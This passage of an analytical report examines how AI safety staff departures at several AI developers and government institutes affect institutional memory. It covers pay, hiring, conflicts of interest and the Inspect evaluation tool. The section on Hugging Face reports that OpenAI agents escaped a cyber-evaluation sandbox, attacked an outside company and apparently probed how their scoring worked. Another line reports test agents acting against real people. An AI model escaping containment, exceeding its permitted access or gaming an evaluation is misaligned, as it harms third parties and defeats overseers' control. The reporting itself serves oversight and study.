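Informal contact with outsiders has become riskier for staff. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. It suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the design of its models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The three dispute this and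 say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

Whoever is right, the company lost three people on the same day who had worked on keeping AI systems' reasoning visible to humans. The dismissals may also make remaining staff reluctant to ask former colleagues for help. A company has to protect its designs, but it can use what former staff remember only if current employees know what they may discuss with them.

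### The attack on Hugging Face

Wired reported Heidecke's departure on Friday 10 July 2026. OpenAI's most serious known safety failure began the next day. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The timing alone does not show that the agents escaped because the safety team had lost its leader.

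The dates do not support that conclusion. Heidecke had told staff only that week that he was leaving, and he may not have left yet. Even if he left at once, his colleagues could not have forgotten much by Saturday. OpenAI had probably chosen the test's design and security settings earlier, while he was still in charge. The reported break-up of Preparedness cannot have caused the attack either, because it happened about two weeks later.

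The attack and the reorganisation could have a common cause. Chen's memo described a company that was training models faster and releasing them sooner. That pressure could have led managers to merge the teams and engineers to miss a weakness in the test environment. The timing also does not rule out that planning the reorganisation distracted people before anyone outside knew about it.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. These findings help explain what the agents did once they could communicate and reach the internet, but they do not identify a person whose absence let the agents do so.

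A change of leadership could more plausibly have affected the response. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An experienced head of safety might have recognised the signs sooner, or known which engineer to call. But four days is not obviously slow for such an investigation, and nobody can know how long it would have taken under Heidecke.

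To show that a poor handover contributed, an investigator would need more specific evidence:

- an alarm that went to someone who had left or changed jobs;
- a known weakness that Heidecke or a member of his team had meant to fix and had not passed on;
- a safety check that staff skipped because nobody knew who was now responsible for it;
- earlier tests with the same design that a more experienced person had stopped in time.

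Agents in one of the UK institute's cyber tests also took action against real people, although the institute's chief scientist and research director had held their posts for years. Stable technical leadership evidently does not prevent such incidents. Both organisations were testing capable agents under conditions that nobody had much experience of controlling.

OpenAI has since published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its defences that covers containment, alignment tests, monitoring and incident response. Such controls can remain in place after a manager leaves, provided that somebody remembers why each one exists.

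### Where the leavers went

Many people who left OpenAI's safety teams still work on AI safety, often at a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic in 2024. Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team, joined him there in January 2026 and reports to him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She had led research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. Her move took that expertise to Anthropic, and OpenAI had to rely on her former colleagues to continue the work on its own chatbot.

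Such moves preserve general skills better than company-specific knowledge. Leike can apply his research judgement to Anthropic's models, but he cannot inspect OpenAI's next model or remind its engineers of an experiment that failed in 2023. He also took with him the kind of working relationships that Jaravel and colleagues found valuable among inventors. If Leike and Vallone worked closely at OpenAI, Anthropic may have gained some of their shared knowledge as well as their separate skills.

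Schulman's moves show why someone's first job after leaving is not enough to judge whether the safety field has kept them. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, but by February 2025 he had moved to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Weng went to the same company. Both remained in AI, but joining a general AI company does not show how much time they still spend on safety.

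Others took their knowledge to organisations that can press all developers to improve. Brundage and Steven Adler, who had led research on dangerous capabilities, founded a non-profit that calls for strict safety standards, according to 莊. Jade Leung and Paul Christiano, both formerly at OpenAI, later took senior posts at the British and American government institutes. Former OpenAI employees are valuable to those institutes partly because they know how such a company makes decisions and whom to ask for access.

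Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, described the move as a sign of the competition for staff among AI companies. It added to OpenAI's expertise but left Anthropic with one fewer person who knew its safety work, so the field gained only if he was more useful in the new job. He had been at Anthropic for nine months, which limited both what Anthropic lost and what he could bring to OpenAI.

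A company can also rehire someone who left. Madry announced on 19 October 2026 that he was returning to OpenAI after five months away, because rapid progress had made safety a central priority. According to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he is working with Pachocki on how the pace and implications of AI progress should shape the company's strategy. He knows why he set up Preparedness as he did, and he and Pachocki were both on the original safety committee. But he has not run the team since July 2024, and two of its later heads have moved to other work. He will have to rely on the people who stayed to tell him how the team's tests have changed since then.

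## Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta: continuity and loss

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has had steadier leadership than OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei still run Anthropic as chief executive and president. But two of its researchers resigned in 2026 with warnings that made news around the world, though only one had worked on safety.

### Two resignations at Anthropic

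Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team from its launch in 2025, according to *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. He left on 9 February 2026, the day he published his resignation letter, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Anthropic had just released its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and some commentators suggested in NDTV's coverage that a compromise on safety might have prompted him to leave.

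The letter only partly supports that theory. Sharma did write about how hard it is to let values govern what an organisation does. But Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, quotes him as saying that the peril came from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just from AI or bioweapons. A researcher with those concerns might have left any AI company.

His own list of his work is more useful for judging what Anthropic lost. It included research on sycophancy (the tendency of chatbots to flatter users), defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and one of the company's first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The defences were already running and could continue without him. Anthropic also kept the safety case, though it may not include his doubts about its assumptions.

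It is unclear who took over Sharma's team, but there is no visible sign that its work stopped. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shows that the company could still detect misuse seven months after Sharma left. It is weaker evidence about his team, because the effects of failing to start new research in the spring would not show until much later.

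Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention, but he had not worked on safety. He did research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which makes models more capable. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gave him three years at the company in its headline, but according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, including only four months at Anthropic. Anthropic therefore probably lost very little institutional memory about safety when he left.

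Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. His warning may be right, but it is a forecast, and he didn't claim that anyone had interrupted safety work.

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon is more informative about the state of that work because he leads alignment science at Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but he stayed at the company. Outsiders can't use how worried researchers are to predict whether they will leave soon.

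The same worry may keep people at the company. Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues regarded the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Someone who believes that has a strong reason not to leave during that period. But if many staff stay because they think Anthropic will handle it better than its rivals, one decision that changes their minds could cause several resignations at once.

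Anthropic has more than one senior person on alignment. Hubinger joined in 2023, and Jan Leike, the former OpenAI team leader, joined in 2024. It is unclear how they divided the leadership in late 2026, but either could probably explain to a newcomer why the company had chosen its main lines of research.

### The founders: stability or dependence?

Anthropic's founders have arranged to keep control after the company sells shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, all seven co-founders will jointly own a company that will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has no financial stake and generally chooses a majority of the board.

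The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. The Trust will take over once enough founders have left. This amounts to a succession plan for control of the company, much more explicit than anything OpenAI has published about its heads of safety.

Control of a company is easier to hand over than knowledge of its past decisions. The Trust could gain power on the day a founder resigns, but its members would not automatically learn why the company had accepted one risk in 2024 and refused another. Anthropic says its trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees would have to rely heavily on the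 technical staff who remained.

The founders' long service is still an advantage. They had worked together at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei vice-president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research site. They brought their working relationships with them, like the inventors who moved together after a bankruptcy. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, or roughly 750 per founder, so most of them must know the early decisions only secondhand.

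No single departure would end the founders' control, but their departures are probably correlated. The chief executive and the president, who also chairs the board, are brother and sister, so a family emergency could take both away. All seven founders stand to become very rich from the same share sale. They also started the company because of shared beliefs about AI, so they are more likely to change their minds together than seven executives hired separately.

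Dependence on founders can also leave assumptions unquestioned. Like the organisation without turnover in March's simulation, seven people who have made decisions together for more than five years may have stopped noticing an assumption that a new head of safety would quickly question. Public disagreement like Hubinger's offers some protection, provided the founders listen to it.

On balance, the founders look more like a source of stability than a risk, mainly because people below them lead the research. Anthropic depends on the founders more for decisions than for experiments. If it had to decide whether to delay a model and lose customers to OpenAI, the outcome could depend on what two or three of them thought.

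Anthropic is also coming to depend on its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company warned that misaligned behaviour by these models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline".

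A model could make a resignation less disruptive, since it can carry on with an experiment and leave a complete record of what it did. But a researcher who goes from running ten experiments a month by hand to reading a model's summaries of a hundred may learn less about why tests go wrong, even though she sees more results. If she leaves, her colleagues may have the records but nobody who can judge whether the model ran the tests properly.

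### Google DeepMind: several leads with long service

Google DeepMind has spread the leadership of its safety work more widely. In a public summary in August 2024, its researchers named Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as leading their work on safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was the executive sponsor. Shah had been at DeepMind since 2020.

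All five were among the roughly 30 people who wrote the company's long plan for technical AGI safety, published in April 2025, as was Victoria Krakovna, who joined in 2016. A paper of that length itself preserves institutional memory, and some of its authors could say which ideas the company had tried years earlier.

The leaders had been there a long time, but much of the team was new. It grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so even if nobody resigned, nearly half of the staff in August 2024 had arrived since the start of 2023. This mix may be healthy, because the newcomers had several experienced people to ask.

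These lists date from before 2026, and some of the leaders may have moved since. The company has lost experienced safety researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the UK institute. No resignation from its safety teams has attracted nearly as much attention as Coxon's, but that is poor evidence of low turnover. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its British staff had contracts barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year. People who are still being paid during that time have a good reason to leave quietly.

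### xAI and Meta: small teams and disputed accounts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a small safety team and lost several of its leaders at about the same time. CNN reported in January 2026 that three had announced their departures: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. In a larger organisation, one of the three might have covered for another until a replacement arrived.

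A former employee told The Verge in February that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Musk replied publicly that safety was everyone's job there and did not need a separate department. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because engineers throughout a company can build safeguards into their own work, as OpenAI now hopes its researchers will. But someone still has to remember which tests the last model failed and check them on the next one, and this may not happen if no one in particular is responsible for it.

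xAI's published safety work was already late before these departures. It issued a draft of its safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and delivered it in August. It also launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, which followed the next month. The later resignations can't explain those delays. More probably, xAI had too few safety staff to begin with, or its managers gave their work a low priority, and either could also have encouraged them to leave.

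xAI's losses went beyond its safety team. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. By the time SpaceX prepared its share offering, some of xAI's key staff, including co-founders, had left, according to the Korean business daily 머니투데이's *머스크도 인정한 스페이스X 리스크…'3030조 IPO'에 그림자* (2026). The merger may have given xAI access to more managers and money, but few SpaceX engineers could have replaced someone who knew how Grok behaved in tests.

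Meta's record is harder to interpret because the company has reorganised its AI work so often. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group. It said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. OpenAI later said something similar about its Mission Alignment staff.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, though it is unclear how many involved safety. In early 2026 its director of alignment was Summer Yue, who had joined from the data company Scale AI in 2025 and had been at Meta for less than a year. Even if Meta's new superintelligence group had several times the five technical safety staff listed in the 2025 field count, she would have had few long-serving colleagues to ask about earlier models.

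NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the risks that new product features pose to privacy and users. The company replied that people would still handle new and complicated cases. Those cases require experience, which reviewers usually gain on routine ones.

### What the companies tell investors

American companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the main risks to their business, and they routinely include the loss of key staff. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. They include a possible failure to retain key staff, which Boston 25 News classed among the "mundane" risks. Nolan listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out. Neither account mentions a specific warning about losing safety researchers.

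SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in May, covers xAI. SpaceX listed a failure to recruit key technical staff as a major risk, according to 머니투데이. It also told investors that Musk does not give the company his full time and attention. Musk was to hold 85.1% of the votes, so SpaceX depends on one part-time leader for decisions that Anthropic has divided among seven founders.

Established companies use similar language. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, warns in its annual reports that losing key personnel could harm it. Meta names its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and in its report for 2023 it added that he takes part in combat sports and other activities that carry a risk of death. These warnings traditionally concern executives and technical talent in general, and do not mention safety staff, who are at most implicitly included in the technical talent.

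Such passages don't measure how likely a risk is. Lawyers write them partly to protect the company from later shareholder lawsuits for hiding a risk, and they have little reason to leave anything out. Anthropic devoted more than twice as many pages to its risks as SpaceX did, but that doesn't mean it is more likely to lose key people.

### The four companies compared

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
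|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior safety leads | Hubinger and Leike on alignment | Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Orr, with Legg as sponsor (2024) | Three announced exits by January 2026 | Yue on alignment (early 2026) |
| Tenure | Since 2023 and 2024; founders since 2021 | Legg since 2010, Shah since 2020 | Unclear | Since 2025 |
| Speed of replacement | Unclear for Sharma | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Visible effect of departures on published safety work | None after Sharma's exit | None by April 2025 | Delays came before the exits | Unclear |

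On this evidence, Google DeepMind was the least dependent on any one safety leader, at least until 2025, and Anthropic has the most stable control at the top. xAI looks the most exposed. As the row on replacement shows, none of the four companies has made it easy to find out how quickly it fills a senior safety post. OpenAI appears more disorderly partly because reporters have followed its appointments so closely.

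Press coverage also distorts the comparison. Coxon, a pretraining researcher with four months' service, drew more than 125 million views with his resignation post, according to Mint. Sharma, who headed a safety team, drew about 1 million with his, according to Particle.news. Coxon's message was more frightening, and giving up shares to leave made him more credible.

Quiet departures rarely make the news. Suppose ten people leave a company's safety teams in a year. Two publish letters of protest, three join a rival, and five take other jobs after training their successors. Someone relying on press coverage would know about the two letters and perhaps one of the moves to a rival, and would conclude that most people leave in protest and nobody hands over their work.

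Non-disparagement agreements can make the sample even less representative. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some former employees had signed them, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Until then, a company with such agreements could have appeared to have less internal conflict than one without them, even if the same number of people had left both for the same reasons.

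Comparing author lists over time offers a partial check, since it can also reveal the departures of people who didn't publish a letter. If most of the researchers listed on a company's 2025 safety reports are missing from its 2027 reports, the company has probably lost experience. A new Anthropic safeguards report listing Sharma's former colleagues would be better evidence of a good handover than what he wrote when he left.

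## Keeping, replacing and sharing people

A safety body that fears losing a specialist can raise their pay, train a deputy, borrow someone from another employer or make it quicker to hire a successor. Governments and companies have tried all of these, but they have mostly recorded how many people a scheme recruited, and rarely how long those people stayed or how well the work went after a handover.

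### Pay and contracts

American federal agencies generally pay by a fixed scale with a legal ceiling. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates the gap with private-sector pay using an entry-level AI or data science job that pays $55,000 in government and $145,000 at a mid-tier technology firm. It also cites a RAND study in which a recruiter said their company paid software engineers more than the most senior federal officials can legally earn.

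Britain's AI Security Institute gets around a similar limit by paying technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus an allowance for their skills. In job advertisements from 2025, the top package of £145,000 combined a salary of about £69,000 with an allowance of about £76,000. This lets the institute compete for developers' engineers without raising pay for every other official on the same grade. Its pension contribution is also based on the salary alone, so it comes to about £20,000 a year instead of £42,000.

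The institute's contracts are flexible too. A researcher who would not resign from a university for a government job might still agree to a year's secondment or a consulting contract. These terms suit people who see the work as a limited period of service, but give them little reason to stay longer.

The institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff on these terms. This growth can't be credited to pay alone, because the institute also offers access to unreleased models and influence in Downing Street. A record of why candidates turned down its offers would help separate these causes.

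The American government can make exceptions to its pay ceiling. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, issued a final rule on higher salaries for up to 400 national security posts, according to Sandiford (2026), in *400 federal positions will now earn salaries of $400,000*. The $400,000 in that title is a maximum. According to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, the posts are meant to recruit investment, engineering, financial and legal specialists to help secure mineral supplies, so few are likely to go to AI testers.

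Permission to pay higher salaries would not help the US centre much without a larger budget. Its $10 million appropriation would pay for 25 people at $400,000 each, with nothing left for other expenses. The House bill that would establish the centre in law provides $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### Faster hiring and the AI Talent Surge

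If a post takes months to fill, the departing specialist has usually left before they can train a replacement. US agencies normally have to score and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets them skip those steps when candidates are scarce. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) granted this authority for several kinds of AI job, and it lasts through 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner, according to Government Executive (2024).

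President Joe Biden's administration used direct hiring in the AI Talent Surge, a recruitment drive he ordered in October 2023. In the first month, AI applications to the government's technology programmes nearly quadrupled, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Agencies planned to hire more than 500 people in the year from September 2024, not counting the Defense Department, and said they would need another 350.

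OPM (2024) confirmed that the surge had brought in about 250 AI specialists by October 2024. They worked across the government on tasks such as shortening waits for Social Security, and probably only a few tested frontier models.

The Trump administration undid much of this in early 2025. An agency can dismiss employees on probation with far less procedure than it needs for established staff. Probation lets managers correct a bad appointment, but it also makes new specialists the easiest people to cut. A body of 40 that hired 30 of its people in the past year has three quarters of its staff on probation, compared with about 20% at a body that replaces a fifth of its staff each year. Rapid recruitment therefore exposes many specialists to dismissal at once. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) gives this as a reason the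 2025 cuts reached so many recent AI hires.

*Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reports that most of the surge's recruits were gone by April 2025, according to former officials. Some had been on probation or fixed terms, and others had worked in technology offices that the administration closed or took over. Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 of the recruits, estimated that 10% of them remained, or about 25 people. She had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so she was estimating from outside government, and there appears to be no official count to check her figure against.

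Some accounts confuse these recruits with the 497 NIST employees whom the administration planned to dismiss. That plan covered people on probation throughout the agency, including some who worked on semiconductor programmes, but *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) described the 497 as AI experts.

The US centre's recent terms of employment carry a similar risk. In CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job notice available in July 2026, the centre offered an appointment that it could extend to four years. It also warned that the recruit might have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job would end unless officials certified in writing that keeping the person advanced the public interest. In early 2025 new employees kept their jobs unless officials acted to remove them, but under these terms the centre could lose a tester because an overstretched acting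 head forgot to complete the certification.

### Two-year tours and reserves

In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Tech Force, which aims to place about 1,000 mostly early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years. By May 2026 it had hired about 200, but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. By November about 500 were at work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. One official blamed the delays on lengthy onboarding, and another blamed them on the preference for veterans. The US centre can avoid that preference through direct hiring.

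Tech Force may do little for AI testing, because safety bodies mainly lack people who can supervise others. Nearly all of the first 500 fellows also started between May and November 2026, so their terms will end within about six months of each other in 2028. A House bill would give such fellows a faster route to permanent federal jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). The US Digital Corps, which took part in the Biden surge, already offered two-year fellowships that led to permanent posts.

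Experts disagree about how much governments should rely on temporary staff. Brookings accepts that tours of duty are useful but argues that agencies also need permanent technical staff, partly because colleagues who dislike a change can wait for a temporary expert to leave. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that the most current expertise is usually outside government. Each argument is reasonable for a different kind of work. A testing body needs permanent staff to remember how it ran last year's tests, but could use temporary experts when a new model raises an unfamiliar problem.

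In June 2026 Trump directed officials to create a reserve of outside AI experts for national security. The reserve has no budget and no law establishing it, so it might not survive a change of administration, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*. The group wants Congress to create a reserve whose members already have security clearance. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a part-time Tech Force reserve and a special authority for hiring highly qualified AI experts.

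A reservist might know current models better than the permanent staff, but she would not know the institute's test environments or whom to ask about them. Regular joint exercises would help, and so would recruiting former testers, who have already learned these things. The institute would also need to know which skills it was short of. Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) recommends that Congress require agencies to list the AI skills they will need, and the posts they will need to fill, over two years. A testing body could also list how many of its current staff can do each job.

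### Deputies, successors and returning staff

A deputy can take over quickly if she has already done the director's work. If she has only read the director's papers, she will know what the companies agreed to but won't have a relationship with their executives. Shared leadership prepares a successor more fully, since each leader already deals with the companies and makes decisions. However, it can slow those decisions and leave staff unsure whose approval they need. It also protects the body less if both leaders would resign over the same dispute.

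Having a specialist and her successor work together for a while is fairly cheap. If the specialist costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), having the successor start two months early costs about $42,000. Scheduling the overlap is harder, because an employee may give one month's notice when recruitment takes six months. Managers can arrange an overlap more easily when they promote a colleague or know from the start when a contract will end.

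The table gives one case of each of four types of handover.

| Type of handover | Case | What the new head already knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal promotion | Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, July 2026 | The company's models and safety teams | Dangerous-capability tests continued |
| Interim head from another agency | Adam Beaumont, UK institute, 2025–26 | Government and intelligence work | Major reports continued; he returned to GCHQ after about 11 months |
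| Acting head with a second job | Arvind Raman, US centre, since July 2026 | NIST, which he had directed for three weeks | Some guidance, but few public test results |
| External hire after a vacancy | Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI's Preparedness team, February 2026 | The work of two rival developers | He moved to another role after about six months |

Four cases are too few to rank these types of handover, because the organisations differed in many ways besides how they chose a leader. For example, Raman took over after officials had reportedly halted the US centre's public reports.

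An acting head can start almost at once. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had named Raman by the day after Fall resigned. But Raman had come to the department from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. He therefore had to learn about NIST and the centre at the same time. Promoting someone from within avoids most of that learning but leaves their old job to fill.

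Former staff who return know the organisation, although their knowledge may be out of date. OpenAI rehired Aleksander Madry after five months. Henry de Zoete, who advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister, returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Five months later he took over the UK institute. A part-time post like this lets a former colleague catch up before taking a bigger job, though the government doesn't seem to have planned it as a handover.

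The Trump administration has had to take back dismissed employees on a much larger scale. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* counts 25,747 cases across the government, based on news reports and press releases. At an agency responsible for nuclear weapons, officials reversed dismissals within 24 hours. A reversal that quick probably saves most of the knowledge, but an AI specialist who had spent a month considering offers from developers would be much harder to recall.

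### Expertise and independence

People who have recently worked for a developer are often best prepared to test its models. They know how its engineers get good results from a model and which of its claims need closer checking. But they may also have friends there, own its shares or hope to go back.

Collin Burns's removal from the US centre was apparently more about the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, his former employer, than about a formal conflict of interest. But a candidate deciding whether to leave a developer for the government can't easily predict whether a political quarrel or a conflict of interest would end the appointment.

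Tech Force has started a legal argument about borrowed managers' ties to their employers. Besides its young recruits, it borrows managers who take unpaid leave from technology companies and can later go back. Its partner companies, which nominate some of these people, include OpenAI and xAI, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. Many of the managers have company shares that they will fully own only after a set period. An American law restricts outside pay for government work, so it was unclear whether they could keep these shares while working for the government.

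The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) approved the arrangement in March, citing a Supreme Court warning against reading the law too broadly. OPM had argued that nearly anyone it wanted to recruit from industry would have deferred pay of this kind, so a strict rule would threaten the whole programme. Ethics experts and public sector lawyers were sceptical. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Cynthia Brown of a watchdog group asked why the government was replacing its former workforce with people who might be "beholden to an outside employer".

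A separate criminal law may limit what the borrowed managers can work on, even if they are allowed to keep their shares. It bars officials from matters that affect the finances of a company they have arranged to work for. The Office of Government Ethics agreed with the Justice Department, in its *Letter to an Agency Counsel dated August 17, 1979*, that leave-of-absence agreements count as such arrangements. A manager on leave from OpenAI might therefore be free to keep her shares but need a waiver to help test OpenAI's models, where she could be most useful.

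A safety body can reduce conflicts by requiring staff to sell shares, disclose their interests or stay out of certain tests. The US centre requires new technical staff to file a financial report within 30 days and another every year, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Selling shares removes a direct financial interest but not friendships or the hope of a future job. It can also be expensive, and the America First Policy Institute lists divestment rules among the reasons government struggles to compete with industry.

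Barring staff from testing their former employer's models also reduces the number of available testers. Suppose an institute has four people who can lead a biological evaluation, and two came from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from a university. Under this rule, only two of them can lead the evaluation of an OpenAI model. If those two left, nobody could lead it, even though the institute would still have two experts in the subject. An institute that applies this rule should therefore count its backups separately for each developer.

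Cooling-off rules make people wait before they deal with a former employer or join a company they have overseen. American ethics rules discourage officials from handling matters involving an employer they left within the past year, although agencies can make exceptions. British civil servants may need approval for their next job, which can come with conditions that last up to two years.

The case for a waiting period is that a tester who expects to join a developer next month may hesitate to give it a bad report, and could tell the company how the government's tests work while that information is still useful. The opposing argument is that such rules deter recruits in a field that already has too few. Someone who earns £145,000 a year for two years and then has to wait six months without pay averages £116,000 a year over the whole period.

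The institute could instead pay people while they wait. If 20 testers on that salary left in a year, six months' pay for each would cost £1.45 million, or about 2% of the UK institute's budget. That seems affordable, although it would be harder for the US centre, which has a much smaller budget. A cheaper rule would let leavers start at once but temporarily bar them from working on how to pass their old institute's tests. This would be difficult to enforce because the institute could not see what leavers told their new colleagues.

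There is little direct evidence that ties to developers make government testers too lenient. The UK institute employs senior OpenAI alumni, and its testers have still found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. That counts against a general reluctance to criticise a former employer, but it can't show whether anyone softened a particular finding. For an important test, the institute could ask someone without ties to the company to review the conclusions. It could then use a former employee's expertise without relying only on her judgement.

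### When people should move on

Trying to keep everyone can be a mistake. A tester who moves from a government institute to a developer may improve the developer's evaluations. One who joins an independent evaluator such as METR increases the number of groups that can check both companies and governments. March's simulation suggests that a newcomer may also correct mistakes that long-serving colleagues share.

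Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the US centre should be able to recruit talented people for tours of duty. These tours spread knowledge in both directions only if some people later return to government. If ten testers leave for developers and only one returns, the centre is mostly training the companies' staff at public expense. A developer that hires a government tester could use her knowledge to make its next model safer, or just to make it score better on the government's tests.

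A safety body should therefore try hardest to keep people whose skills nobody else on staff has, at least until a colleague has learned them. If only one person can calibrate the chemistry grader, paying her a bonus to stay another six months may be good value, provided she spends some of that time training a successor. The institute may lose little by letting her go to METR if three colleagues can already do her job, and it gains a contact there who will answer its questions.

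## Putting knowledge into software, documents and rules

A testing body can try to record what its staff know in a form that their successors can use after they leave. The UK institute has put much of its testing method into Inspect, software it released publicly in May 2024. Developers have written safety duties into their policies, and governments have begun to require some of the same records by law.

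### What Inspect preserves

The user guide for AISI's *Inspect* software divides each test, called a task, into three parts. The dataset contains the questions, usually with correct answers or marking guidance. The solver produces the model's answer, with a single request or by letting the model work as an agent with tools. The scorer marks the result by matching text, using another model to grade it or applying a custom rule.

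One example is a question about how to store passwords securely. The solver first tells the model to answer briefly, as one security expert to another. Because a good answer can take many forms, the scorer uses a model to judge whether the response agrees with the reference answer. In another example, an agent searches an isolated computer for a hidden flag. It can submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages, and the scorer checks whether the flag appears in what it submits.

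A new employee or another institute can use this file to run the test with one command. The saved settings matter because they can greatly affect the score. A model with a 30% chance of finding the flag on each independent attempt will succeed about 66% of the time when given three attempts. A successor who knew only the final score might give the next model a single attempt and wrongly conclude that it was less capable.

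The file doesn't include the original tester's reasons for choosing three attempts and 30 messages. She may have been saving money, or she may have found that older models kept repeating the same steps after 30 messages, in which case her successor should raise the message limit for a better model.

Some settings can also change without anyone noticing. Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the tester names another grader. Someone who reruns an old file on a new model may therefore change the grader as well as the model being tested. The file may also depend on a dataset that another organisation hosts, or on a model that its developer has since withdrawn.

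Inspect keeps detailed logs, so a newcomer can read what the model did at each step, but interpreting a failure still takes tacit knowledge.

### Who keeps the software working

AISI reported that Inspect had more than 50 contributors in 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 240. According to AISI, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then retired its own system and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, which other governments also use.

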